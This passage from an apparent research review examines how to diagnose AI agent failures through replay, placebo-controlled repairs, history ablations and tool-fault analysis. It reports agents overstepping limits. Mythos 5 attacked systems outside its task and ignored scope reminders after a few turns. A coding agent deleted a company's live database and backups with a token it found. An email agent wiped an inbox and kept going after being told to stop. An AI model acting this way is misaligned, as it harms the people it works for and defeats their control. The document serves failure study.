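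The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which two runs diverged. All runs of a given state started from the same seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded actions re-executed, against the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored snapshots, against one another | 0 | 0 |
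| Restored snapshot, against the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored snapshot with its place in the random sequence, against the live run | 0 | 0 |

The next number in a random sequence determined whether each tool call failed, but the snapshots did not record the position in that sequence. The live run was partway through the sequence by the time of the snapshot, while each restored copy started from the beginning. The five copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but at different points from the live run. Re-executing the recorded actions worked because it advanced the sequence to the right position. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position with the snapshot, the divergence disappeared.

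The 9 and 20 divergences are about the number expected (11 and 20) if the copies had drawn their tool failures independently of the live run. So the snapshots reproduced the probability of tool failures but not the specific failures, which could be good enough for a study of rates. But if someone ran five continuations from five such copies, all five would have the same pattern of tool failures, and the agreement between them might be mistaken for a reliable result.

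The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried its calls until they succeeded. Someone checking only outcomes would therefore have concluded that the replay was perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether a real model would behave differently after such a mismatch. It probably would sometimes, since an extra error message changes its context, but the size of the effect is unknown.

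They found a different fault in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Restoring the saved database files had no effect at first because the software kept using a copy in memory. The software gave no error message, and only a comparison of the restored data with the original revealed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every claim based on replay to come with a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original run under a fixed test policy. Their experiment shows why restored copies must be compared with the live run, or with one rebuilt from the recorded actions, and not only with each other. For a claim about one run, the certificate should report the share of restored runs with identical observations. For a claim about rates, it should report whether average results agree within a margin chosen in advance. Researchers should also test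 whether the check detects deliberate changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 single changes to saved states and detected all of them, although this kind of test can't reveal something that the snapshot never contained.

A certificate covers only what the test policy touches, so a script that never opens the calendar doesn't test whether the calendar was restored correctly. And zero divergences in 24 states would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, even if the states were a random sample. Still, the measurement takes little work compared with the experiments that depend on it, and requiring it seems reasonable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports a certificate. Shah's software for resampling every step comes closest, because it is designed to report how often replayed actions match, but the paper gives no figure.

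### Why a repaired run needs a placebo

Suppose a reviewer blames step 30 for a failure, restores the run to that point, and corrects the step, and the agent then succeeds. Even if the restoration is perfect, the rerun might have succeeded without the correction.

Luan and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task without advice repaired 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29%, and advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73%. Researchers who tested only the critic could have reported 20 repaired failures without learning that rerunning the task without advice repaired more.

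Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns, even though the temperature was 0 throughout. A rerun can also succeed without fixing what went wrong in the original run. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, and it originally failed because it never found the data. In a rerun, it didn't find the data either, but it guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

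Canale and Soulis build a control for this into the score of their benchmark, ReplayRCA. In the part that tests diagnosis after the fact, a model reads a complete failed run and names one step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. The benchmark restores the environment to just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue on its own five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action $a_t$, which is the paired placebo. With $S = 1$ for a success, the score is

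$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} S_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} S_j(t, a_t)$$

The placebo starts from the same step and goes through the same restoration, so subtracting its result removes the agent's own chance of recovering and any effect of the restart.

The tasks take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, with customers, orders, refunds, internal documents and three warehouses. In a typical task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, and the agent has to find the current policy rather than an outdated one, deduct earlier refunds and apply an annual cap. The environment contains no randomness, so the software can restore a state by re-executing all the earlier actions and confirming that every observation matches the original byte for byte. A program grades the result by comparing refunds, cancellations, stock and emails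 with the correct ones. The benchmark also deletes or shortens free text in the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't simply send the agent instructions.

Canale and Soulis selected failures that were likely to recur, because it is hard to measure a correction's effect on a run that would usually have recovered without it. They began with 792 attempts by small models, of which 124 ended in a clean failure. They had the agent attempt each of these tasks twice more and kept the 78 that it failed at least two times out of three. They then replayed the agent's original action at the first irreversible step, such as a refund, and dropped any run that recovered more than one time in five. This left 62 systematic failures with an average of 66 steps.

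Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and about four of these would look significantly different by chance even if all the models were equally good. After a correction for this, no difference was significant. The models may well differ, but 62 failures are too few to rank them. Reasoning effort also complicates the ranking, because the Claude models ran below their maximum. When Canale and Soulis gave Claude Haiku 5.5 more room to reason, its score rose to 47.4.

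When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action, the replay succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a "diagnosis" that changed nothing would therefore appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures. With the placebo subtracted, this diagnosis scored −0.6 points. Spontaneous recovery is surprisingly common here for failures that were selected for being stable, probably because the selection tested only one step per run. Models also differed in how often they chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest raw success rate, 53.2%, but fell to ninth after the subtraction.

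In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer, got the refunds right, and sent a defective email at step 43. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email at that step. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, so their causal repair was 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of five did for the placebo at that step, so its score was −60. The two placebos probably differ because restoring the run to step 42 lets the agent write the email again, while the placebo at step 43 sends the same defective one.

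Scores for single runs are imprecise. Even if the replacement made no difference, a gap as large as five successes against one would occur about 5% of the time, and the −60 could easily be due to chance. Averages over 62 runs vary much less.

A high score doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the refund can each rescue the run, and the benchmark accepts either fix, but only the earlier one could be the decisive step. Five of the 62 failures weren't fixed by any model, perhaps because they contained several separate mistakes and the benchmark allows only one replacement. The results also come from a single simulated office, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

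A precaution that takes less compute is to require success twice. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair of a coding agent's run only if a second replay also solves the task. If an agent recovers by itself 27.7% of the time and the two replays are independent, an ineffective repair still passes about 8% of the time. The rule also rejects some real repairs that work most of the time but not always.

### How much noise replay adds

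Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used the same kind of control on more varied tasks. They studied local errors, such as a failed tool call or a wrong click, that don't decide the result of a run on their own. For each of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark, they took 50 failed and 50 successful runs, restored them to the point of an error, and either corrected the error or left it unchanged. Four of the seven combinations show the range:

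| System and benchmark | Failures rescued with no change | Failures rescued by correction | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The middle column shows that nearly all of the success on GSMPlus, a mathematics test, could be due to the agent having another try. Without that column, the corrections would look about equally effective in the top three rows.

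Many successful runs also failed when replayed with no change. In five of the combinations, between 82% and 100% of the successful runs succeeded again, but only 40.2% did for MrlX, which does web research, and 36.7% for Magentic-One on a test of general assistants. Either the original successes were partly luck, or the restored situation differed from the original. The placebo corrects the comparison in both cases but doesn't show which explanation is right. A replay certificate could help show that.

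Restoring more of the original run makes the same failure more likely to recur. Luan and colleagues found that 80.78% of their replays ended in the same failure as the original, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. The difference was about 10 percentage points when they could reuse only two or three steps and about 26 when they could reuse nine or more. The agents' later choices still varied. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings gave three different unsupported answers.

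### What nobody can restore

Live websites change, and they react to being used. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a request normally the first time but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests. A stored copy of the original answer helps only if the agent makes the same request. If a correction sends the agent to a page that the original run never visited, no stored answer exists.

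Other people's behavior is even harder to restore. In the Mythos 5 incident, the outcome depended on how quickly PyPI's staff removed the package and which security firms happened to scan it. Nobody can recreate those people's circumstances, and rerunning the recorded actions on the real internet would publish the malicious package again, so the replay has to be simulated. Anthropic's rates therefore apply to the real internet only to the extent that the simulated results resembled what the real internet would have returned. This is less of a problem for continuations of one or ten actions than it would be for hundreds.

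The model may also produce different outputs from the same input, even at a temperature of 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round their results. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the scores of the candidate tokens and occasionally change which one ranks first.

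Thinking Machines Lab asked a model to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent, such a difference can lead to a different action, then a different tool result, and so on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that coding agents' runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

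Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can make its answers repeatable. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs above temperature 0 repeatable too.

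Customers of a hosted model usually don't have this option. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model and reproduced none of four calls, but they reproduced all 34 on a system they controlled. Four calls are very few, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But without repeatable calculations, the counterfactual methods in the last section can't guarantee the same choices by reusing a run's original random numbers, even when nothing else has changed. Outside investigators with ordinary access to a hosted model can still estimate rates if the company hasn't updated or withdrawn it. To find out what would have happened in one particular run, they would need the company to keep the exact model and serve it repeatably.

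## Trajectory ablation: which part of the history mattered?

Researchers who can restore an agent's environment can also run trajectory ablations, in which they keep the environment the same and change only what the model sees. Suppose the agent that tidies the shared drive deletes the wrong invoice at step 40. The reason might be a search result at step 20 that listed the invoice as a duplicate, the 30 deletions already in the history, or just the length of the context. To test the first explanation, researchers restore the drive to its state before step 40, correct the search result in the model's context, and let the agent continue many times. They then do the same with the original context and compare the two failure rates.

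If $x$ is the restored state of the world, $h$ the original history, $h'$ the edited one and $Y = 1$ a failure, the effect of the edited part is

$$\Delta = P(Y = 1 \mid x, h) - P(Y = 1 \mid x, h')$$

A positive number means this part of the history made failure more likely. The unedited continuations serve the same purpose as the paired placebo. With 50 continuations on each side, the 95% interval can extend as far as 20 percentage points either way, so detecting small effects takes many more continuations. Anthropic also performed ablations when it edited its incident transcripts to add signs that a company was real or that nobody had authorised an attack, though it used a simulator instead of a restored world.

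Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort such edits into four classes:

- Repaired history: researchers correct the agent's earlier errors, as if it had never made them.
- Changed source: the words stay the same, but they now appear to come from somebody else, such as the user instead of the model.
- Length-matched filler: the history keeps its length and number of turns, but its content becomes harmless or idealised.
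- Injected error: researchers insert a mistake, an outdated value or a compaction summary where there was none.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run the matching test from a restored state with a replay certificate. Few people do this. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models code summaries of 41 papers on agent failures, one model found one paper that restored a running state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. The best experiments on edited histories so far therefore mostly involve puzzles and games, where there is little or no world to restore.

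### Repaired histories and injected errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested both repaired histories and histories with injected errors in one experiment. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Either the longer context was lowering their accuracy, or their own earlier mistakes were making new ones more likely.

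To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error couldn't make a later turn wrong through arithmetic alone. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history is due to length, and any further loss as the share of errors rises is due to the errors, since the length stays the same.

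Both explanations were partly right. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and worse still as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with a repaired history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. But a group of Qwen3 models that reason before they answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Policies therefore differ in whether their own past errors affect them. Agents in real work can't ignore their earlier results, though, so the Qwen3 finding may not apply to them.

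### The same claim from a different source

Models often overlook errors in their own reasoning that they would catch in someone else's text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on the text causes this. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they also presented the same claim as a user message, a tool result or a memory block entry. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

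In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside label raised the correction rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. These figures are for the most effective label in each combination, so they slightly overstate the effect. The largest increase was on logic puzzles, where Llama-3.3-70B never identified the error in its own reasoning but did so 93% of the time when the claim also came from a user.

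This experiment adds a second copy of the claim under a new label rather than moving the original out of the model's reasoning, so the copy could help just by drawing attention to the error. Chen and colleagues checked this by repeating the claim inside the reasoning, and the correction rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B identified the error 16.7% of the time with no copy, 40.0% with a copy set apart by meaningless tags, and 70.0% with a copy in a memory block. Setting the claim apart therefore accounts for about 23 points of the 53-point gain, and the label for the other 30.

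The label hardly changed the models' final answers, because they often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake. The finding is therefore better evidence about whether a model will report an error than about whether the error will do damage. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all with errors the model had previously left uncorrected, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

### Eighty rounds of invented cooperation

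Replacing part of a long history with filler of the same length tests whether the history's content causes the harm. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play up to 500 rounds of a trust game. Both players earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect, but a player can earn even more in the short run by betraying a cooperative partner. Most models rarely cooperated when they could see the last 80 rounds. The researchers then replaced 78 of those rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated.

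| Model | 80 real rounds visible | 2 real rounds visible | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

Length can't explain the difference between the first and last columns, since the history has 80 rounds in both. The middle column, from a separate condition, suggests that the invented rounds have an effect of their own. Hiding the old defections brings Llama-3.3-70B to about 51%, and replacing them with cooperation brings it to 97%. The invented rounds are false evidence that the partner is trustworthy, so the 90-point gain comes from both removing evidence of defection and adding evidence of cooperation.

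The 97.4% also includes feedback. The researchers edited the history in every round, so once both players started to cooperate, the two real rounds showed cooperation as well. The figure therefore reflects hundreds of edits that built on one another, not the effect of a single edit at one step.

Liu and colleagues tested whether any invented history could have had this effect. In a different game, they compared invented histories of pure cooperation with ones that mixed cooperation and defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time with the first kind and 3.1% with the second, so the content clearly mattered for that model. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time with both.

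Reasoning doesn't always reduce the influence of a model's history. In the trust game with 80 real rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it had to answer without written reasoning, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning gave more space to past defections and made retaliation easier to justify, whereas the Qwen3 models' reasoning about sums left out their past answers.

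### When a mistake also changes the world

In these experiments a mistake exists only in the text, but an agent's mistake can also change the world. Suppose the agent on the shared drive deletes a needed invoice at step 12 and has to report the month's total at step 60. Researchers could combine either state of the drive with either version of the history, and the failure rates might look like this:

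| | History shows the deletion | History omits the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice missing | 70% | 90% |
| Invoice present | 25% | 10% |

The total effect of the deletion is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, or 70% − 10% = 60 points. The direct effect is the part due to what the agent sees, with the world held fixed. With the invoice missing, it is 70% − 90% = −20 points, so seeing the deletion helps, presumably because the agent then knows it has to restore the file. Let $R(x, h)$ be the failure rate in world $x$ with history $h$, and let 1 stand for "with the mistake" and 0 for "without it". Then

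$$\underbrace{R(x_1,h_1) - R(x_0,h_0)}_{\text{total: } 60} = \underbrace{R(x_1,h_1) - R(x_1,h_0)}_{\text{direct: } -20} + \underbrace{R(x_1,h_0) - R(x_0,h_0)}_{\text{through the world: } 80}$$

An investigator who repaired only the history would conclude that the deletion had done no harm. The direct effect also depends on which world the researchers hold fixed. With the invoice present, it is +15 points, because the agent wastes time looking for a backup of a file that is still there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the agent would not normally encounter a repaired history in a damaged world. To measure the total effect, researchers have to restart before the mistake or change the history and the world together.

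*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the world can matter. The benchmark contains 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains, mostly of three related bugs each. In one condition, the repository starts each task with the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. In another, the agent inherits the repository as its own earlier fixes left it, but starts a new conversation. In a third, it also keeps the old conversation.

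On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs with a reset repository, 36.5% with an inherited one, and 36.9% when they also kept the conversation. Results were practically the same on the first bug in a chain. The whole loss came from later bugs, which were no harder than the first when the repository was reset.

The inherited repository accounted for a loss of about 22 points, while the old conversation made an average difference of only 0.4 points. That difference isn't a clean direct effect, because agents with and without the conversation wrote different fixes and ended up with different repositories. The average also hides a gain of 4.6 points for GPT-5.5.

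When Jin, Tung and colleagues could trace a later failure to an earlier fix in one shared file, the earlier fix had usually left something out. In one project, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. This is not environmental bad luck, just as it wasn't when the Opus 4.6 checkpoint knocked out its own target. Some later tests are exceptions because they check for requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

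The benchmark also labels an individual failure a "chain error" if the same model fixed the bug in a reset repository but not in the inherited one. With unsummarised histories, 48% of the failures on the second and third bugs were chain errors. This label is less reliable than the averages because it compares only two runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug in either repository, half of its failures in the inherited one will be labelled chain errors by luck alone. A second run in the reset repository would show how often this happens.

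### A reminder that wears off

To study why Mythos 5 kept going in the PyPI incident, Anthropic researchers returned to points near the model's harmful actions and added a user message stating that only systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between this message and the point where it had to act.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
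|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model nearly always followed the reminder when it was the last thing in its context, but three turns of its own activity were usually enough to override it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. If each rate comes from 20 replays, which would fit the round numbers, the difference between 55% and 40% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 90% and 40% could not.

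To place a reminder three turns back in a finished transcript, researchers have to keep the turns that follow, in which the model carries on as if it had never read the reminder. If the model would have stopped 90% of the time on first reading it, only about one real run in ten would reach such a history. The 60% failure rate therefore measures how strongly a few turns of bad behaviour pull the model along, not how often a reminder fails after three turns. This pull matters most for limits that appear at the start of a long task, when there is nothing yet to stop.

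A policy is a rule for responding to histories, so the momentum can depend on the history and still be a fault of the policy. A misleading history can excuse an action, but the history in this test contained a clear instruction and a record of the model's own attacks. A good agent would still obey an instruction from three turns earlier, so this looks like a policy failure. The original prompt set no such limits, however, so the test reveals a weakness in the policy but doesn't show that a forgotten instruction caused the incident.

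Developers can fix a policy failure without changing the policy. For example, a harness could repeat the reminder before every risky action. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect of old errors on models that don't reason before answering. But a fix in the harness protects only the people who use that harness.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing a step

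Ablation can also test a diagnosis made from a transcript. *DoVer* (2025) tests a proposed cause by returning to a saved step in a multi-agent run, editing the plan or message there, and letting the agents continue. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faulty step, inserts a repair message written for that diagnosis, and reruns the agent. If the outcome changes, it uses this as evidence to revise its choice of step. On four benchmarks, *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same auditor model.

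As with ReplayRCA, a successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired step was the original cause. The content of the repair message may also correct a mistake made at an earlier step. Suppose an agent has to report sales for March but opens the February file at step 5 and copies the figures at step 30. A reviewer blames step 30 and inserts the message "Make sure these are the March figures". The agent notices the problem, opens the right file and succeeds. But the mistake was at step 5, and the same message would probably have worked at any step in between.

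To detect this, researchers can insert the same repair at a step they don't suspect. If it works equally well there, the information in the message made the difference, and the success provides little evidence about the suspected step. Lin and colleagues use both wrong-step controls like this and placebos. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin's team ran these controls at a temperature of 0.2 and the main replays at 0, so the comparison isn't exact.

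The controls affect how strongly a successful repair supports a diagnosis. Suppose a reviewer thinks a diagnosis has a one-in-three chance of being right, and repairing the true cause works 80% of the time. If the agent would otherwise recover 28% of the time, about the rate in OpsWorld, one successful repair raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to 59%. If a helpful message at the wrong step works 50% of the time, the same success raises it to only 44%.

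A step may still be at fault even if repairing it doesn't save the run. The corrective message may have been unclear, or a second mistake may have been enough to cause the failure.

Interrupting an agent can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a critic model that accurately predicted which runs would fail. When it intervened during runs, success fell by up to 26 points on tasks that agents usually completed and rose by 2.8 points on a benchmark where they usually failed. A placebo that only replays the original action doesn't control for the disruption of a new message. A better control would insert an irrelevant message of similar length at the same step.

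### Edits that look wrong

An edit can also change more than its author intended. When Sinha and colleagues altered the answers of models that wrote out their reasoning, the answers no longer matched the reasoning above them. They generated matching reasoning with a program, but the models still got worse as the errors increased. They also tried deleting the old reasoning to remove a distraction, but then the models stopped reasoning altogether.

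Other edits may reveal to the model that it is being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic added a line to a network tool's output stating that a host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Network tools don't normally print this, so a model already looking for signs of a simulation might take the line as evidence of one, or as an instruction from the people running the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its insertions and simulated tool results may have produced unrepresentative behaviour.

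Wording also affects the result, even when an edit looks natural. Chen and colleagues tried five versions of their request to audit the reasoning, all with much the same meaning, and the benefit of the memory label ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points. Someone who had tried only the least favourable version might have concluded that the label has no effect. Testing several wordings of each edit, with a few draws from each, therefore gives a more trustworthy result than taking many draws from one wording.

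Researchers can reduce these problems by taking replacement text from the model's own output in similar situations, as Macar and colleagues recommend for reasoning. They can also ask a separate copy of the model whether the transcript looks altered, and include a control edit that rewords the passage without changing its meaning. If the rewording changes the failure rate as much as the real edit does, the content of the passage probably wasn't the cause.

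Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that would combine most of these precautions, but nobody has run it yet. It would use eight versions of each history, matched for length except for one short control, and start them from the same restored states to measure the effects of length, errors and source separately. With the planned 288 states, it could detect effects of about 8 to 10 points. That is small enough to detect the large effects in puzzles and games, but the experiment could miss smaller ones in real work.

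## Tool and infrastructure faults

A tool fault occurs when a tool does not meet its specification. If the agent on the shared drive compares two different invoices and the comparison tool reports that they are identical, the tool is at fault. The same definition covers infrastructure, such as a network that is open although its operators meant to seal it. How well the agent dealt with the fault needs a separate test.

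### Problems that resemble tool faults

A tool can work as specified and still let an agent do a lot of damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and its single command also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database, that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk, and that Railway's API had always carried out authorised commands immediately. The API therefore met its specification, but its design was risky because it lacked the 48-hour period in which people could reverse deletions made through Railway's dashboard. Railway recovered the data and has since added the delay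 to the API.

A tool's output can also be correct but unhelpful. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical-records tool that returned only part of a patient's history by default, to save resources. Agents often carried on as if they had the whole history. An error message that reads only "request failed" is similarly unhelpful when the agent has left out a date.

Sometimes the harness loses information that the model needs. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that the agent deleted her entire real inbox. In a post that Simon Willison quotes, Yue explained that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait. Whether this was a fault depends on what the harness was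 supposed to preserve. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it several times to stop. This was a model failure if the harness delivered those messages, and a harness fault if it held them back until the agent had finished.

### What a competent agent would have done

We can judge the agent's part in an incident by asking whether a competent agent with the same information would have avoided the harm. That information should include anything the agent could have learned from an easy check, because otherwise an agent could avoid blame by never checking. It should not include what people found out afterwards.

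An agent can fail this test whether or not a tool was faulty:

| | A competent agent would have avoided the harm | A competent agent would have done the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tool broke its specification | A payment tool wrongly reports a failure, and the agent pays again without checking the account | A normally reliable tool reports two different invoices as identical |
| Tool met its specification | An agent deletes a live database with a token it happened to find | A records tool returns half a history, with no sign that anything is missing |

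The top right is environmental bad luck, and the bottom right is bad design. In the top left, both the tool and the agent need fixing.

Investigators can apply the test by giving the same history to other models or to an experienced person. Comparing only with other models is risky because they may share the weakness. When Anthropic replayed the point at which its research model was about to attack neighbouring machines, Opus 5 held back less often than the original model, but that does not make the attack a competent choice.

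### How agents respond when a call fails

When a tool call fails, harnesses normally add both the call and the error message to the context, expecting the model to learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item stops a run just before a mistake. The mistake is a correct call with a typical error added, such as a missing argument, so that every model faces exactly the same items. Gumaan then compares how likely the model is to write the bad call before and after seeing it fail. If $h$ is the context, $a$ the bad call and $o$ the error message, the corrective gain is

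$$G = \log \pi(a \mid h) - \log \pi(a \mid h, a, o)$$

The gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the record of the failure made them more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always picked their top-scoring token, they produced an exact copy of the failed call 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Nearly all of these copies came from the three models in the SmolLM2 family, and two of the other three models never produced one.

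To test whether the models had misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The chance of a repeated call rose almost as much as with the error message, so the models were mostly copying: 83% of the effect came from having the call's text in the context. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, error messages slightly discouraged repeats, but the effect of copying was typically about 61 times as large.

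Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the context that had produced the mistake.

Gumaan concludes that the problem is in the harness, but by the test above it is a policy failure that a better harness can prevent. The tool rightly rejected a bad call, the harness recorded this accurately, and a competent agent with the same record would have tried something else. The failure may also be specific to small models. A line fitted through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on this estimate.

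Song and colleagues studied larger models. They took 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five benchmarks and found the first subtask that went wrong in each. They sorted the failures into six types:

- The agent doesn't find information it needs.
- It loses track of where it is, for example which folder it is in.
- It makes a mistake in processing a tool's output.
- It breaks a rule of the domain, such as an airline's policy on changing bookings.
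- It doesn't follow the user's instructions.
- It runs out of turns or tokens.

Song and colleagues raised average success by between 6.7% and 12.5%, depending on the benchmark, by revising only the tools, though the tools' original behavior was not a fault in the strict sense. The revised records tool showed how many records existed and how many it had returned, the airline tool blocked changes that broke the rules, and a shop's tool returned products already sorted by price. The average gain was 11.8% on the tasks used to design the revisions and 7.0% on new ones.

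Changing a tool can fix a failure even if the tool wasn't broken. One agent, for example, had collected the right customer-service times but miscalculated their average. When the researchers gave models only the information needed for a calculation that had gone wrong, the models consistently got it right, so the rest of the context had apparently distracted them. A tool that returns the average removes the problem, although the old tool had worked correctly.

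Repairing a tool can also expose other problems. On the medical tasks, the improved records tool eliminated all ten of GPT-4.1's failures to find information, but four runs then exceeded their limits, some because of the extra data.

### How much infrastructure changes a score

Infrastructure also affects benchmark scores. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limit, the server killed a task's container (its isolated workspace) as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

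| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No significant change |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the resources cut the 5.8% error rate by almost two-thirds but had no significant effect on the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. A fault in a failed run is therefore not necessarily a but-for cause of the failure.

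Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so the extra resources must have done more than prevent crashes. They also let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one task, some models installed a large set of data-analysis software and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others did the mathematics with Python's standard library and stayed within the limit. A server that enforces its stated limit isn't faulty, so these crashes are partly evidence about the models' strategies. How much the models are to blame depends on whether they could have found out the limit.

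The effect is smaller on less demanding tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software bugs, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Scores also vary by chance. In the 60,000 runs behind *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked.

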